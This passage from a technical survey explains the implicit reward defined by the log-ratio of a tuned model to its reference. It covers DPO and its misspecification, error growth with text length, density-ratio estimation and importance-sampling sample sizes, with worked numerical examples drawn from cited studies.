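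The model could produce only 1,024 different outputs, so Guo and colleagues could compute every probability exactly. After 5,000 updates, the average KL divergence from the theoretical optimum had fallen from 0.216 to 0.030. The change also had nearly the form the formula predicts, since raising or lowering only the hinted answer, by whatever amount fitted best, accounted for about 97 per cent of the difference between the answer distributions before and after training. These results support the formula well for a tiny model with a simple reward and a penalty for moving away from a known reference. A large language model trained on a complicated reward could end up much farther from its optimum.

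The derivation optimizes the distribution separately for each prompt, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts. In the same experiment, the second phase contained only questions with hints, so neither the reward nor the penalty applied to questions without them. The model's answers to those questions still changed substantially, so the log-ratios there are not zero, even though they don't correspond to any reward used in training. Shared parameters may also prevent the network from reaching the optimum, because it may be unable to express the probabilities that are optimal for a particular reward.

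Finally, the reward may not match what the developers wanted. Guo and colleagues deliberately gave the same reward for following hints from two sources. One source was right 47.5 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, which is no better than chance with four answers. After training, hints from the second source also moved the model's answers substantially. A high log-ratio for those answers would correctly measure the reward. If the training had been meant to produce right answers, the reward would have been the mistake, and no calculation with the two models' probabilities could have revealed it.

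### A reward for every pair of models

The most basic objection to the formula is that it always works. Take any two language models that give positive probability to the same responses, choose any positive β, and define

r(x, y) = β × ln [T(y | x) / ref(y | x)]

Multiplying ref(y | x) by e^(r(x, y)/β) then gives exactly T(y | x), so Z(x) is 1 and the tuned model is the optimum for this reward. The calculation doesn't depend on how either model was made. For example, Llama is the optimum for some reward with Gemma as the reference, and a model damaged by adding random noise to its parameters is the optimum for some reward with the undamaged model as the reference. If the damaged model is the reference instead, the undamaged model is the optimum for the same reward with its sign flipped.

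Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) use this generality in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*. They first prove that in a large sample of texts from a model trained with a reward, the average reward divided by β and the average log-probability under the reference model add up to roughly a constant, so a sample with more of one has less of the other. They then extend the result to models trained without a reward by constructing a "secret" reward from the log-ratio. For such a model the result is true almost by definition, because the secret reward divided by β plus the reference model's log-probability equals the tuned model's log-probability plus a constant, and the average of that sum is roughly the same in any large sample.

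The existence of an implicit reward is therefore not evidence that a model has values or goals, or that anyone trained it towards any. To learn something from the reward, we need to test a claim about it that could be false. The claim might be about the reward's form. In the hint experiment, for example, a single bonus for the hinted answer accounted for nearly all of the change in the answers, whereas an arbitrary change would have needed a separate reward for almost every output. The claim might also be about something outside the two models, such as which of two new responses people will prefer, or how a third model will change if someone trains it on the recovered reward.

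Tan and colleagues describe an interpretation that does make such a claim. Suppose a judge marks every text as acceptable or not. Among the responses that the reference model writes and the judge accepts, a response y has the frequency

ref(y | x) × P(accept | x, y) / P(accept | x)

If the tuned model gives the distribution of reference-model responses that a judge accepts, the log-ratio is the logarithm of a response's chance of acceptance, minus a constant for the prompt. In the example about France, a judge who accepted "Paris." every time, "Paris?" 37 per cent of the time and "Lyon." 14 per cent of the time would turn the reference probabilities into those of the tuned model. One can test this interpretation by showing the responses to the judge.

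### Whether demonstrations contain a reward

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce a log-ratio that can be read as a reward. Suppose developers sample many responses from the base model, keep those that a judge accepts, and tune the model until it reproduces the distribution of accepted responses. The log-ratio is then the logarithm of the probability that the judge accepts a response, up to a constant for each prompt, even though the training used no reward and no penalty. But demonstrations usually come from people or other models, and then the log-ratio also reflects how those people or models write.

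In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that ordinary supervised fine-tuning always learns an implicit reward of the same kind as DPO's. They start from the goal of matching the distribution of the demonstrations, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They then rewrite this as a search for the reward whose best model, under the same penalty, matches the demonstrations.

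The closed formula for the best model gives the reward as β times a log-ratio, plus terms for the expected future reward. The mismatch is measured by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. After substituting for the reward, the quantity left to maximise is the ordinary objective of supervised fine-tuning, the average log-probability of the demonstrations, minus terms treated as constant.

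Some of these steps don't fully support the conclusion. The simplification from total variation is valid only for rewards between −½ and ½, and nothing in supervised fine-tuning keeps the implicit reward in that range. Wang and colleagues also assume that the model is already optimal for some reward when training starts, which is true of every model.

A more serious difficulty follows from a point they make themselves: the base model's log-probability is a constant in the final objective, so it doesn't affect the updates, and nothing keeps the tuned model close to the base model. With enough data and a flexible enough network, any two base models tuned on the same demonstrations would end up with the same probabilities. Their implicit rewards would still differ because the ratios have different denominators.

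Suppose the demonstrations contain "Lyon.", "Paris?" and "Paris." in the proportions 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. If the base model's probabilities for these answers are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, "Paris." has an implicit reward 2 points higher than "Lyon." when β = 1. If they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the reward of "Paris." is 0.7 points lower than that of "Lyon." instead. The demonstrators gave the same answers in both cases, so the difference can't reflect what they valued. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, by contrast, different reference models lead to different tuned models, but dividing each tuned model's probabilities by those of its own reference gives the same reward differences.

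The experiments by Wang and colleagues don't settle the question. Since no penalty holds the model near its base, they reasoned that smaller training steps might substitute for one. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at a twentieth of the usual learning rate and then applied DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent. This is useful for training, but smaller steps could help for many reasons. They also tuned four copies of a Llama model on separate quarters of one data set and used the models' outputs to estimate the expected future reward at each step of worked mathematics solutions. The four sets of estimates put the steps in nearly the same order. But the copies share a base model and similar data, so their outputs would probably match on many quantities unrelated to reward.

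For a model trained only on demonstrations, it is usually safer to read the log-ratio as a comparison of frequencies, as in the previous section. The log-ratio measures quality if the demonstrations were selected for quality from what the base model would have written.

### The advantage of a single token

The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, which raises the question of whether each token's contribution means something too. Oh and colleagues prove that it does if the model is optimal. The statement needs two quantities from the theory of reinforcement learning. The value V(s) of an unfinished text s is the reward that the best model can expect from that point on, after subtracting future KL penalties. Q(s, a) is the same expectation once the model has chosen the token a, without the penalty for that choice. Their difference is the advantage of the token, and for the best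 model

β × ln [T(a | s) / ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The proof applies the earlier derivation to a single token, with Q in place of the reward. The term β × ln Z, previously an unknown constant, is the value V(s).

The three answers about France can serve as a small example if each city name is one token and the punctuation mark after it is another. The reference model begins with "Lyon" or "Paris" with equal probability. After "Lyon" it always writes a full stop, and after "Paris" it writes a question mark 60 per cent of the time and a full stop 40 per cent of the time. The whole answers have the same probabilities as before, and β is again 1.

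| Text so far | Next token | Q | V | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Lyon | 0 | 1.027 | −1.027 |
| (none) | Paris | 1.523 | 1.027 | +0.496 |
| Paris | ? | 1 | 1.523 | −0.523 |
| Paris | . | 2 | 1.523 | +0.477 |

The scorer awards points only for complete answers, but the word "Paris" already has a positive log-ratio because better answers begin with it. The question mark completes an answer worth 1 point, but its log-ratio is negative because 1 is less than the 1.523 points that could be expected before it. The log-ratios don't show when the scorer awards points. A scorer that gave one point for "Paris" and another for the full stop after it would produce the same four log-ratios.

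Here, the average advantage of the model's own choices is β times the KL divergence at each position, which is positive wherever training changed the probabilities. In standard reinforcement learning, that average is zero. Oh and colleagues' description of the advantage as a comparison with the model's average choice is therefore slightly misleading. At the start of the answer about France, the average is 0.22, so a token with a log-ratio of 0.1 would be worse than the model's average choice.

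The log-ratios of the two tokens in "Paris." add up to 0.496 + 0.477 = 0.973, the log-ratio of the whole answer. In this sum, the value after "Paris" appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving the reward minus the value at the start. The average or minimum of the token log-ratios may work well in practice, but neither equals the reward minus a constant.

The cancellation also requires the model's choice to fully determine the next state of the text. This is true when a model writes alone, but an agent also receives search results, error messages and replies from users, which it can't predict with certainty. Suppose an agent can either guess, for no reward, or consult a website that works half the time, earning 2 points if the site works and nothing if it doesn't. The reference model chooses each option half the time, and β = 1. Consulting the site is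 worth 1 point on average and the value at the start is 0.62, so the log-ratio of consulting it is 0.38, whether the attempt earns 2 points or none.

In general, the reward for a token is

r(s, a) = β × ln [T(a | s) / ref(a | s)] + V(s) − average of V(s′)

where s′ is the state after the environment has responded. The formula contains the average value of the possible next states, while the next token's formula contains the value of the state that actually occurred. In an unpredictable environment these two differ by the agent's good or bad luck, so they don't cancel. Nobody can work out the missing terms from the two models' probabilities alone. The advantage formula remains exact, because Q and V are already averages over everything that the environment might do.

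Oh and colleagues therefore propose the log-ratio as a score for an agent's decisions. One of their experiments used FrozenLake, a game in which luck matters because each intended move succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. Choosing attempts by the ratio to the true reference was better than choosing at random, but it often missed the attempts that had succeeded.

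## Tails, long texts and distant distributions

A log-ratio is the exact difference between the log-probabilities two models assign to a text, but it only estimates facts about the world, such as how much more frequent the text is in medical notes than on the web. Errors in both models affect this estimate, and they can be large when the text is long or contains improbable words, or when the two sources are very different.

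### The errors of two models

Write q for the true distribution of the tuning texts and p for the true distribution of the base model's training texts. A model's error on a text is the logarithm of its probability divided by the true one. The estimated log-ratio is then the true one plus the difference between the two errors:

ln [T(y) / B(y)] = ln [q(y) / p(y)] + ln [T(y) / q(y)] − ln [B(y) / p(y)]

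Averaged over texts from q, the left-hand side is

KL(q ‖ B) − KL(q ‖ T)

This is Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's identity again, applied to the tuning texts. The true average is KL(q ‖ p). The tuned model's error can only lower the estimate, because a KL divergence is never negative, but the base model's error can move it either way. Suppose the true average is 50, KL(q ‖ B) is 58 because the base model assigns too little probability to medical notes, and KL(q ‖ T) is 3. The estimate is then 58 − 3 = 55, or 5 too high. The two models alone aren't enough to detect this error. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that a model's divergence from its data source depends on the source's unknown probabilities.

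Some of the errors cancel because the tuned model began as a copy of the base model. Suppose the name of a village has a probability of one in a million at some position in both sources, and both models give it one in ten million. Each model's log-probability is too low by 2.3, but the errors cancel and leave the correct log-ratio of zero. Two unrelated models would be unlikely to make the same error.

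Cancellation fails when fine-tuning should have changed a probability but didn't. Suppose a drug name's true probability at a given position is one in 10,000 in medical notes and one in a million on the web. If the tuning data contained too few examples to change the model's probability for that name, the models' log-ratio is still zero, but the true log-ratio is 4.6.

Errors that depend on rarity don't cancel either. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) compares models with a known target distribution and reports that they underestimated the probability of well-formed sequences, by more the rarer the sequence was, and overestimated the probability of rare ill-formed ones. Text typical of the tuning data is usually rarer in the base model's data. If both models follow this pattern, the base model underestimates the probability of such text more than the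 tuned model does, and the log-ratio comes out too high.

Interpreting the ratio as a reward involves only one of these errors, the tuned model's distance from its optimum. The KL penalty uses the reference model's actual probabilities, so the denominator isn't an estimate.

### How errors grow with length

The error of a long response is the sum of the errors of its tokens. If every token has the same bias b, the total bias over n tokens is n × b. If the errors are instead independent noise with standard deviation s, they partly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of s × √n.

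If a tuned model's per-token errors are noisy, they are also biased. At each position, the average of T/q over tokens drawn from q is one, because the tuned model's probabilities add up to one. The average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average, which is zero here, so the average error, log(T/q), is negative. For small errors with standard deviation s, it is about −s²/2, so noise of 0.2 per token comes with a bias of about −0.02.

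| Tokens | Total bias | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 100 | −2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | −20 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | −200 | 20 |

These are the tuned model's errors on texts from q, before any cancellation with the base model's errors. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task with three sequence lengths and found the same linear growth. At the end of training, the models' divergence from the data source was proportional to the sequence length.

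This growth in error may do little harm to a test of origin, because the evidence grows too. If each token adds 0.1 to the true log-ratio, 1,000 tokens add 100, and an error of −20 does not change the result. Comparing two similar responses is harder. If both have 1,000 tokens and their true log-ratios differ by 2, the biases cancel, but the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 8.9. If that noise follows a bell curve, the estimates rank the two responses correctly only 59 per cent of the time.

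Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model whose probabilities are wrong for a subject may get a whole paragraph wrong. If errors came in blocks of ten identical values, the noise over 1,000 tokens would be 20 instead of 6.3. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses differences between generation and training software, similarly replaces the number of tokens with an effective number because the tokens' contributions are correlated.

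It is also unclear how stable such software errors are. Li and colleagues treat the part of the mismatch due to numerical differences as roughly fixed during training, and separate it from the growing part due to outdated model weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch as a whole changes during training. Measuring it once at the start may therefore not be enough.

### Large ratios in rare text

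Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of one token from one in a billion to one in a million, and that of another token, in a different context, from 0.2 to 0.6. The first has a log-ratio of 6.9 and the second only 1.1. But the first token will still almost never appear, while the second will appear in 60 of every 100 responses instead of 20. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the first change therefore contributes only about 0.000006 to the KL divergence, and the second contributes 0.38.

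Training barely constrains the probability of a very unlikely token. When another token is correct, giving the unlikely one a probability of one in a million raises the loss by only about a millionth of a nat. A thousandfold change in its probability can therefore be a side effect of updates that improved the model's predictions of other words.

Rare tokens that fine-tuning made much less probable matter when the text being scored comes from a source other than the two models, such as a person, a third model or a paraphrase. If 99 tokens each add 0.05 to the log-ratio and one rare token adds −6.9, the total is −1.95, although nearly every token became more probable. Weighting each token's log-ratio by its average probability under the two models would reduce this effect.

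A small KL divergence between the tuned and base models makes extreme log-ratios rare among the tuned model's responses but doesn't rule them out. Chen and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, for any N above e, at most a fraction KL / (ln N − 1) of these responses have a ratio of N or more. With a divergence of 0.1, at most 1.1 per cent can have a log-ratio of 10 or more.

The bound covers only responses that the tuned model writes. Suppose the base model answers with a particular insult 1 per cent of the time, and fine-tuning reduces this to 10^−50. The divergence is only 0.01, but the insult's log-ratio is about −110. Reducing the probability further to 10^−500 would change the log-ratio to −1,147 but leave the divergence practically the same, because the tuned model would practically never write the insult in either case.

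Rare responses can also have a large effect on the average reward. Raising a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.02 to the divergence. If the scorer mistakenly gives that response a reward of a million, the average reward rises by about 1,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes models that obtain very high average rewards in this way while staying close to the reference model. This can happen only when the reward has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of higher rewards falls off too slowly, so bounding the reward prevents it.

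### Learning a ratio from examples

Statisticians have two main ways to estimate a density ratio from samples. They can fit a model to each source and divide, as the ratio between a tuned and a base model does after supervised training. Or they can train a classifier to tell the sources apart. With equally many texts from each source, the best possible classifier gives a text from q the probability

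c(y) = q(y) / [q(y) + p(y)]

so c / (1 − c) is the density ratio. A text that the classifier attributes to q with 90 per cent confidence has a ratio of 9.

A classifier trained to tell two sources of text apart needs to learn only how they differ, while two separate models must each learn everything about the language. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* that fitting the two densities separately hardly works for language because errors accumulate. This argument is strongest for unrelated models, since a tuned model and its base share many errors, which cancel in the ratio.

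Classifiers estimate the log-ratio poorly when the sources are far apart. If the true log-ratio of a typical text is 30 and the classifier estimates 10, it gives the right source a probability of 99.995 per cent. Correcting the estimate would reduce the loss by only 0.000045 per text, so the training data provide little information about whether the log-ratio is 10 or 30. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared when the KL divergence exceeded about 20 nats, the unit of a natural logarithm.

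They demonstrated this failure with two bell curves centred on the same point, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could express the true ratio exactly, and they found the best setting by searching a grid. With 10,000 samples from each curve, the estimate was still far off, so a limited sample is enough to cause the failure. The divergence of the narrow curve from the wide one is only 13.3 nats, which suggests that 20 nats is a rule of thumb rather than a sharp limit.

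Their remedy is to insert intermediate distributions and multiply the ratios between neighbours:

q / p = (q / m1) × (m1 / m2) × … × (mk / p)

Each classifier now has a difficult task, so it learns its ratio accurately. On the bell curves, this telescoping method did better with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. On another artificial problem, with 320 variables, it remained accurate at 80 nats.

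A divergence of 20 nats is small for text, since an average difference of 0.04 nats per token adds up to that in 500 tokens. The density chasm is a problem for people who have to learn a ratio from samples, but anyone who has both language models can calculate their ratio directly, however far apart the models are. Splitting that ratio across training stages resembles telescoping but doesn't make it more accurate.

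### Weights and sample sizes

Some sampling problems remain even when the ratio of every text is known exactly. Suppose someone has responses from the base model and wants to know how often the tuned model would apologise. They can count each response that apologises T/B times, then divide the total by the number of responses. This method, called importance weighting, gives the right answer in expectation.

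Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the weights have a mean of one and a variance of

sum over all y of T(y)² / B(y), minus 1

Their guarantees weaken as this sum grows. In one example, the samples come from a narrow bell curve and the target is a bell curve ten times wider, so a few points far from the centre get very large weights and dominate the result. In one of their classification experiments, the sampling distribution was 0.3 times as wide as the target, and the error stayed close to 50 per cent even with 5,000 training points. When it was 0.75 times as wide, learning succeeded quickly.

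Length makes this worse. Suppose a response consists of 50 independent yes-or-no choices, each with a 0.2 probability of "yes" under the base model and 0.6 under the tuned one. For a single choice, the weight is 3 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", and the sum in the formula is 2. For the whole response, the sum is 2^50, or about 10^15, which suggests that nobody could collect enough samples.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the variance overstates how many samples are needed. If most of the target's log-ratios are close to their average, the number needed is about e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. The divergence in the example is 19.1 nats, which requires about 200 million samples. A divergence of 20 nats would require about 485 million.

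Most of the tuned model's responses have a log-ratio near KL, so they are about e^KL times less probable under the base model. It therefore takes about e^KL samples from the base model to get one such response. This estimate is rough because log-ratios vary. In the example, their standard deviation is 6.2, which corresponds to a factor of about 500 in the sample size.

A sample that is too small may look reliable. In this example, a thousand base-model responses would usually have an average weight below 0.01, although the true average is 1. Their weights would also vary little in absolute terms, because the sample would contain none of the heavily weighted responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common check, which estimates the variance from the sample itself, can pass at a sample size that doesn't depend on the two distributions.

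They propose checking instead whether the largest weight is a small share of the total, but they also construct a case where this check fails. Suppose the base model writes a certain response once in a million attempts, the tuned model writes it half the time, and the two models otherwise write the same things in the same proportions. Until that response appears, every weight is about 0.5, so the check finds no problem.

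*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) adds that the variance can be infinite while the KL divergence is finite. The error bound it derives from the same theorem falls with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. Large weights also affect a popular estimator of the KL divergence, which adds B/T − 1 to the log-ratio of each response from the tuned model. This term averages zero and prevents negative estimates, but Amini and colleagues found that it can make the variance unbounded. B/T is very large when a response is much less likely under the tuned model than under the base model.

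These sample sizes apply when the available responses come from a different model from the one being studied, for example when reinforcement learning reuses responses from an earlier version. They don't apply to computing the log-ratio of a given text, which takes no sampling. The exponential rule also doesn't always hold for language models. Chen and colleagues derive a similar rule for how many attempts a model needs to produce a good response. Since the divergence grows with length, the number of attempts should grow exponentially as texts get longer. In their graph-reasoning experiments, however, generating many attempts and keeping the best one worked across the lengths they tried.

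A large divergence can be harmless. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.001, and we estimate that probability from the event's frequency in 500 examples. The event has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing, which would make the estimate zero and the divergence infinite. Yet the fitted model would still cover 99.9 per cent of what happens. One rare event dominates the average log-ratio, so the condition that log-ratios stay close to their average doesn't hold.

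### Density-ratio estimation in alignment

Several recent methods for training language models borrow from this theory by fitting the ratio during training instead of calculating it afterwards. Xiao and colleagues train a classifier to separate demonstrations from a model's own responses. The classifier's score is β times the log-ratio of two language models, plus a constant, so improving the classifier directly improves the tuned model.

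In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) propose training on a similar question about single responses, namely whether each came from the reference model or the ideal tuned one. This constrains the level of each log-ratio, whereas DPO constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so both can fall together.

DPO belongs to the same family. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) reformulates DPO as estimating a likelihood ratio, and *BSO* (2026) applies the same framework to safety training. The framework measures error by a Bregman divergence. If a tangent to a convex curve f is drawn at the estimated ratio, the divergence is how far the curve lies above that tangent at the true ratio.

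The choice of curve determines how much large ratios count. Suppose the estimate is half the true ratio. With the curve for least squares, the penalty is 0.125 when the true ratio is 1 and 125,000 when it is 1,000. With the curve for logistic regression, the penalties are 0.12 and 0.31. Least squares therefore lets a few responses with extreme ratios dominate training.

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, use the logistic curve to avoid the Bradley-Terry formula. Their data consist of single responses that people have marked as good or bad. They assume that the reference model's responses are a mixture in which a fixed share t is good:

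ref = t × good + (1 − t) × bad

Under this assumption, the ratio of bad to good responses can be calculated from the ratio of the reference model to the distribution of good responses. They substitute the tuned model for the distribution of good responses and train it until the calculated ratio fits the data. They prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the tuned model converges to that distribution, whatever formula people's choices follow. Its log-ratio to the reference model would then be a true log density ratio.

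The guarantee is weak for long texts. The error bound contains 1/m², where m is the probability of the least likely good response. If that response has 100 tokens with a probability of one half each, 1/m² is about 10^60, so no realistic amount of data would make the bound informative. Training was also unstable, so Higuchi and Suzuki added a function that limits the effect of large ratios, which made it work in practice.

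Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that this modification invalidates the guarantee. They instead fit the ratio of the density of good responses to the density of the whole mixture. Since good responses make up a share t of the mixture, this ratio can't exceed 1/t, and the factor 1/m² disappears from the bound. On a data set with only one marked response per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 17.3 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 15.7 per cent for the older method. On a data set with a good and a bad response to every prompt, the two methods did about equally well.

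Win rates measure the quality of the responses, not the accuracy of the ratio. The limit on the ratio depends on the mixture assumption. Takahashi and colleagues set t to the share of good responses in each data set, 0.39 and 0.5, which limits the log-ratio of an entire response to 0.94 and 0.69 respectively, however long it is. But if the reference model answers a difficult prompt well only once in 100 attempts, the good answers should have a ratio of 100, or a log-ratio of 4.6. They acknowledge that the share can vary between prompts, and suggest estimating it for each prompt with a small additional model.

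## What preference data leave undetermined

DPO uses people's choices between two responses to fit the margin in implicit reward between them. The implicit reward can rank responses differently from the reward behind those choices, even when the labels are clean, meaning that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and every choice is recorded correctly.

### Rewards that the model cannot express

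The derivation of DPO assumes that the tuned model can give any probability to any response. But a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so most reward functions aren't the implicit reward of any setting of those parameters.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in that case. Write p(a, b) for the true chance that people prefer response a to response b, p̂(a, b) for the chance that the implicit reward predicts, and n(a, b) for the number of comparisons between the two. With unlimited data, DPO minimises

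sum over all pairs of n(a, b) × KL(p(a, b) ‖ p̂(a, b))

because the DPO loss equals this sum plus the entropy of people's choices, which training can't change. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express. If the true reward is in that set, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. If it isn't, the model has to get some pairs wrong, and the counts determine which.

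Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The base model has θ = 0, so each response has a probability of one third. The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, plus a shared constant. Matching the true margin between A and C requires βθ to be 1, but matching the margin between B and A requires −½, and matching the margin between B and C requires −2, so no value of βθ fits all three pairs.

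If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO gives βθ close to 1. The table compares the result for β = 1 with the best result reinforcement learning could achieve with the same model, the true reward and the same β.

| Response | True reward | Base | DPO | Log-ratio after DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | +0.69 | 0.09 |
| B | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −1.31 | 0.66 |
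| C | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.31 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.85 | | 2.42 |

DPO gets the margin between A and C exactly right, but the probability of B, the best response, falls from 33 to 9 per cent, and the average reward falls below that of the base model. More data or better optimisation wouldn't help, because the example already assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimum. A less extreme imbalance can also lower B's probability. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once comparisons of A with C make up more than about 65 per cent of the data. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, DPO raises B's probability to 48 per cent.

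Reinforcement learning with the true reward can't lower the average reward at its optimum, because staying at the base model incurs no penalty. But the optimal model's log-ratios still rank A below C, even though A has the higher reward, because this model can only make B more probable by making A less probable. The best available model's implicit reward can therefore misrank responses.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that a limited model learns the best fit to the preferences, which may not be the closest fit to the true reward. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives the optimum of the DPO loss without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula and finds that this optimum depends on which responses are in the data.

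Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives every response in the training data an extra adjustable number and adds it to the response's implicit reward in the loss. Without constraints, these numbers could account for all the preferences and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalises them unless they form a set of rewards under which reinforcement learning would leave the base model unchanged. In the example, that means equal numbers for A and B, since a small change in θ raises the probability of one as much as it lowers that of the other. The true rewards 2, 3 and 1 then split into −½, ½ and 0 for the model and 2½, 2½ and 1 for the extra numbers. This gives βθ = −½ however rare the comparisons with B are, as long as there are some. For large β, reinforcement learning reaches the same value. For β = 1, it would move θ about twice as far as AuxDPO does, but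 in the same direction.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In all 12 comparisons, models trained with AuxDPO gave the better response a higher score more often than models trained with DPO. They also trained the largest model, a version of Llama 3.1, on general preference data and tested it on exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Its accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. These gains fit the theory, but AuxDPO's extra numbers might also help in other ways, for example by reducing the effect of mislabelled pairs.

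### Responses that nobody compared

A flexible model can still go wrong on responses that are missing from the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) analyse this in terms of coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*. They call coverage global if no model that training could produce makes any response more than C times as probable as the reference model does. This holds if the reference model gives every response a probability of at least 1/C, but for long texts C would have to be extremely large.

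They show what can happen without global coverage using an example with three responses, one of which the reference model never produces. Suppose it produces each of the other two half the time, and both have a true reward of 0, so the best tuned model is the reference model itself. Suppose also that β is 0.1 and DPO learns an implicit reward of −0.1 for both. The margin between them is right, and each reward is off by only 0.1. But each response's probability is now e^(−1), or about 0.37, times its value under the reference model, which leaves 63 per cent for the third response. The KL divergence is infinite because the reference model gives that response zero probability. A smaller error would give the third response less probability, but the divergence would still be infinite.

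This proves that a model's implicit reward can be accurate on the reference model's responses while the model fails badly elsewhere. Gopalan and colleagues object that it doesn't prove DPO would ever arrive at such a model. In their own example, DPO fails despite global coverage, with C = 3. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' result, because they prove that global coverage is sufficient only when the implicit reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, and the one-parameter model in the example can't achieve that accuracy.

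Reinforcement learning needs less coverage because it applies the KL penalty to the responses that the model currently writes. If the model started to write the third response, the penalty would rise at once. Song and colleagues prove that when explicit rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence can't exceed 2R/β, so coverage matters only for models within that distance. The guarantee can be weak, since the limit is 100 nats when R = 5 and β = 0.1.

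They also tried adding such a penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, estimates the KL divergence from unlabelled responses that the model writes during training. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5 per cent and a divergence of 49, compared with 44.4 per cent and 69 for DPO. Full reinforcement learning still did better, so poor control of the divergence is probably not DPO's only weakness.

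Another option is to collect new comparisons as the model changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, 2026) study a version of DPO in which the current model writes each new batch of responses and a judge compares them. Each round brings the model closer to the optimum, so the next batch covers the relevant responses better. In their simplified setting, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows like ln(1/ε), while it can grow like 1/ε² for any method that only uses responses from the original model. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The advantage depends on a judge who can label the new responses correctly.

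### Margins without levels

Even for responses in the data, a margin determines only the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose the base model gives a preferred and a rejected response a probability of 0.2 each, and β = 1. The following three tuned models then have the same DPO loss.

| | Preferred | Rejected | All others | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.693 |
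| Tuned model 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 2.303 | 0.095 |
| Tuned model 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.303 | 0.095 |
| Tuned model 3 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.9989 | 2.303 | 0.095 |

The implicit reward of the preferred response is 0.69 in the first tuned model, −0.69 in the second and −5.30 in the third. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as one equation in two unknown probabilities, with a line of solutions along which both can shrink towards zero. If the data connected every possible response through comparisons, the margins would determine all the levels, because the probabilities must add up to one. But preference data usually contain only a few responses to each prompt.

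Training doesn't correct a fall in the probabilities of both responses either. DPO's updates weaken as the margin grows, and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) notes that this happens however improbable the two responses have become.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss improves while the preferred responses become less probable. Other researchers had already observed this and blamed causes such as limited model capacity or long responses, but Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur with a single prompt and one-word answers. They trained models to say whether they agreed with a statement. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but variants such as "yes",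 which mean the same thing, became more probable. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", became more probable.

Their explanation involves the vectors a model uses to represent tokens. A network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state with that token's vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For simplicity, suppose each vector is a single number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is −1 − (−2) = 1. A step of size 1 in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, which widens the margin between them as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes"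 by 1.

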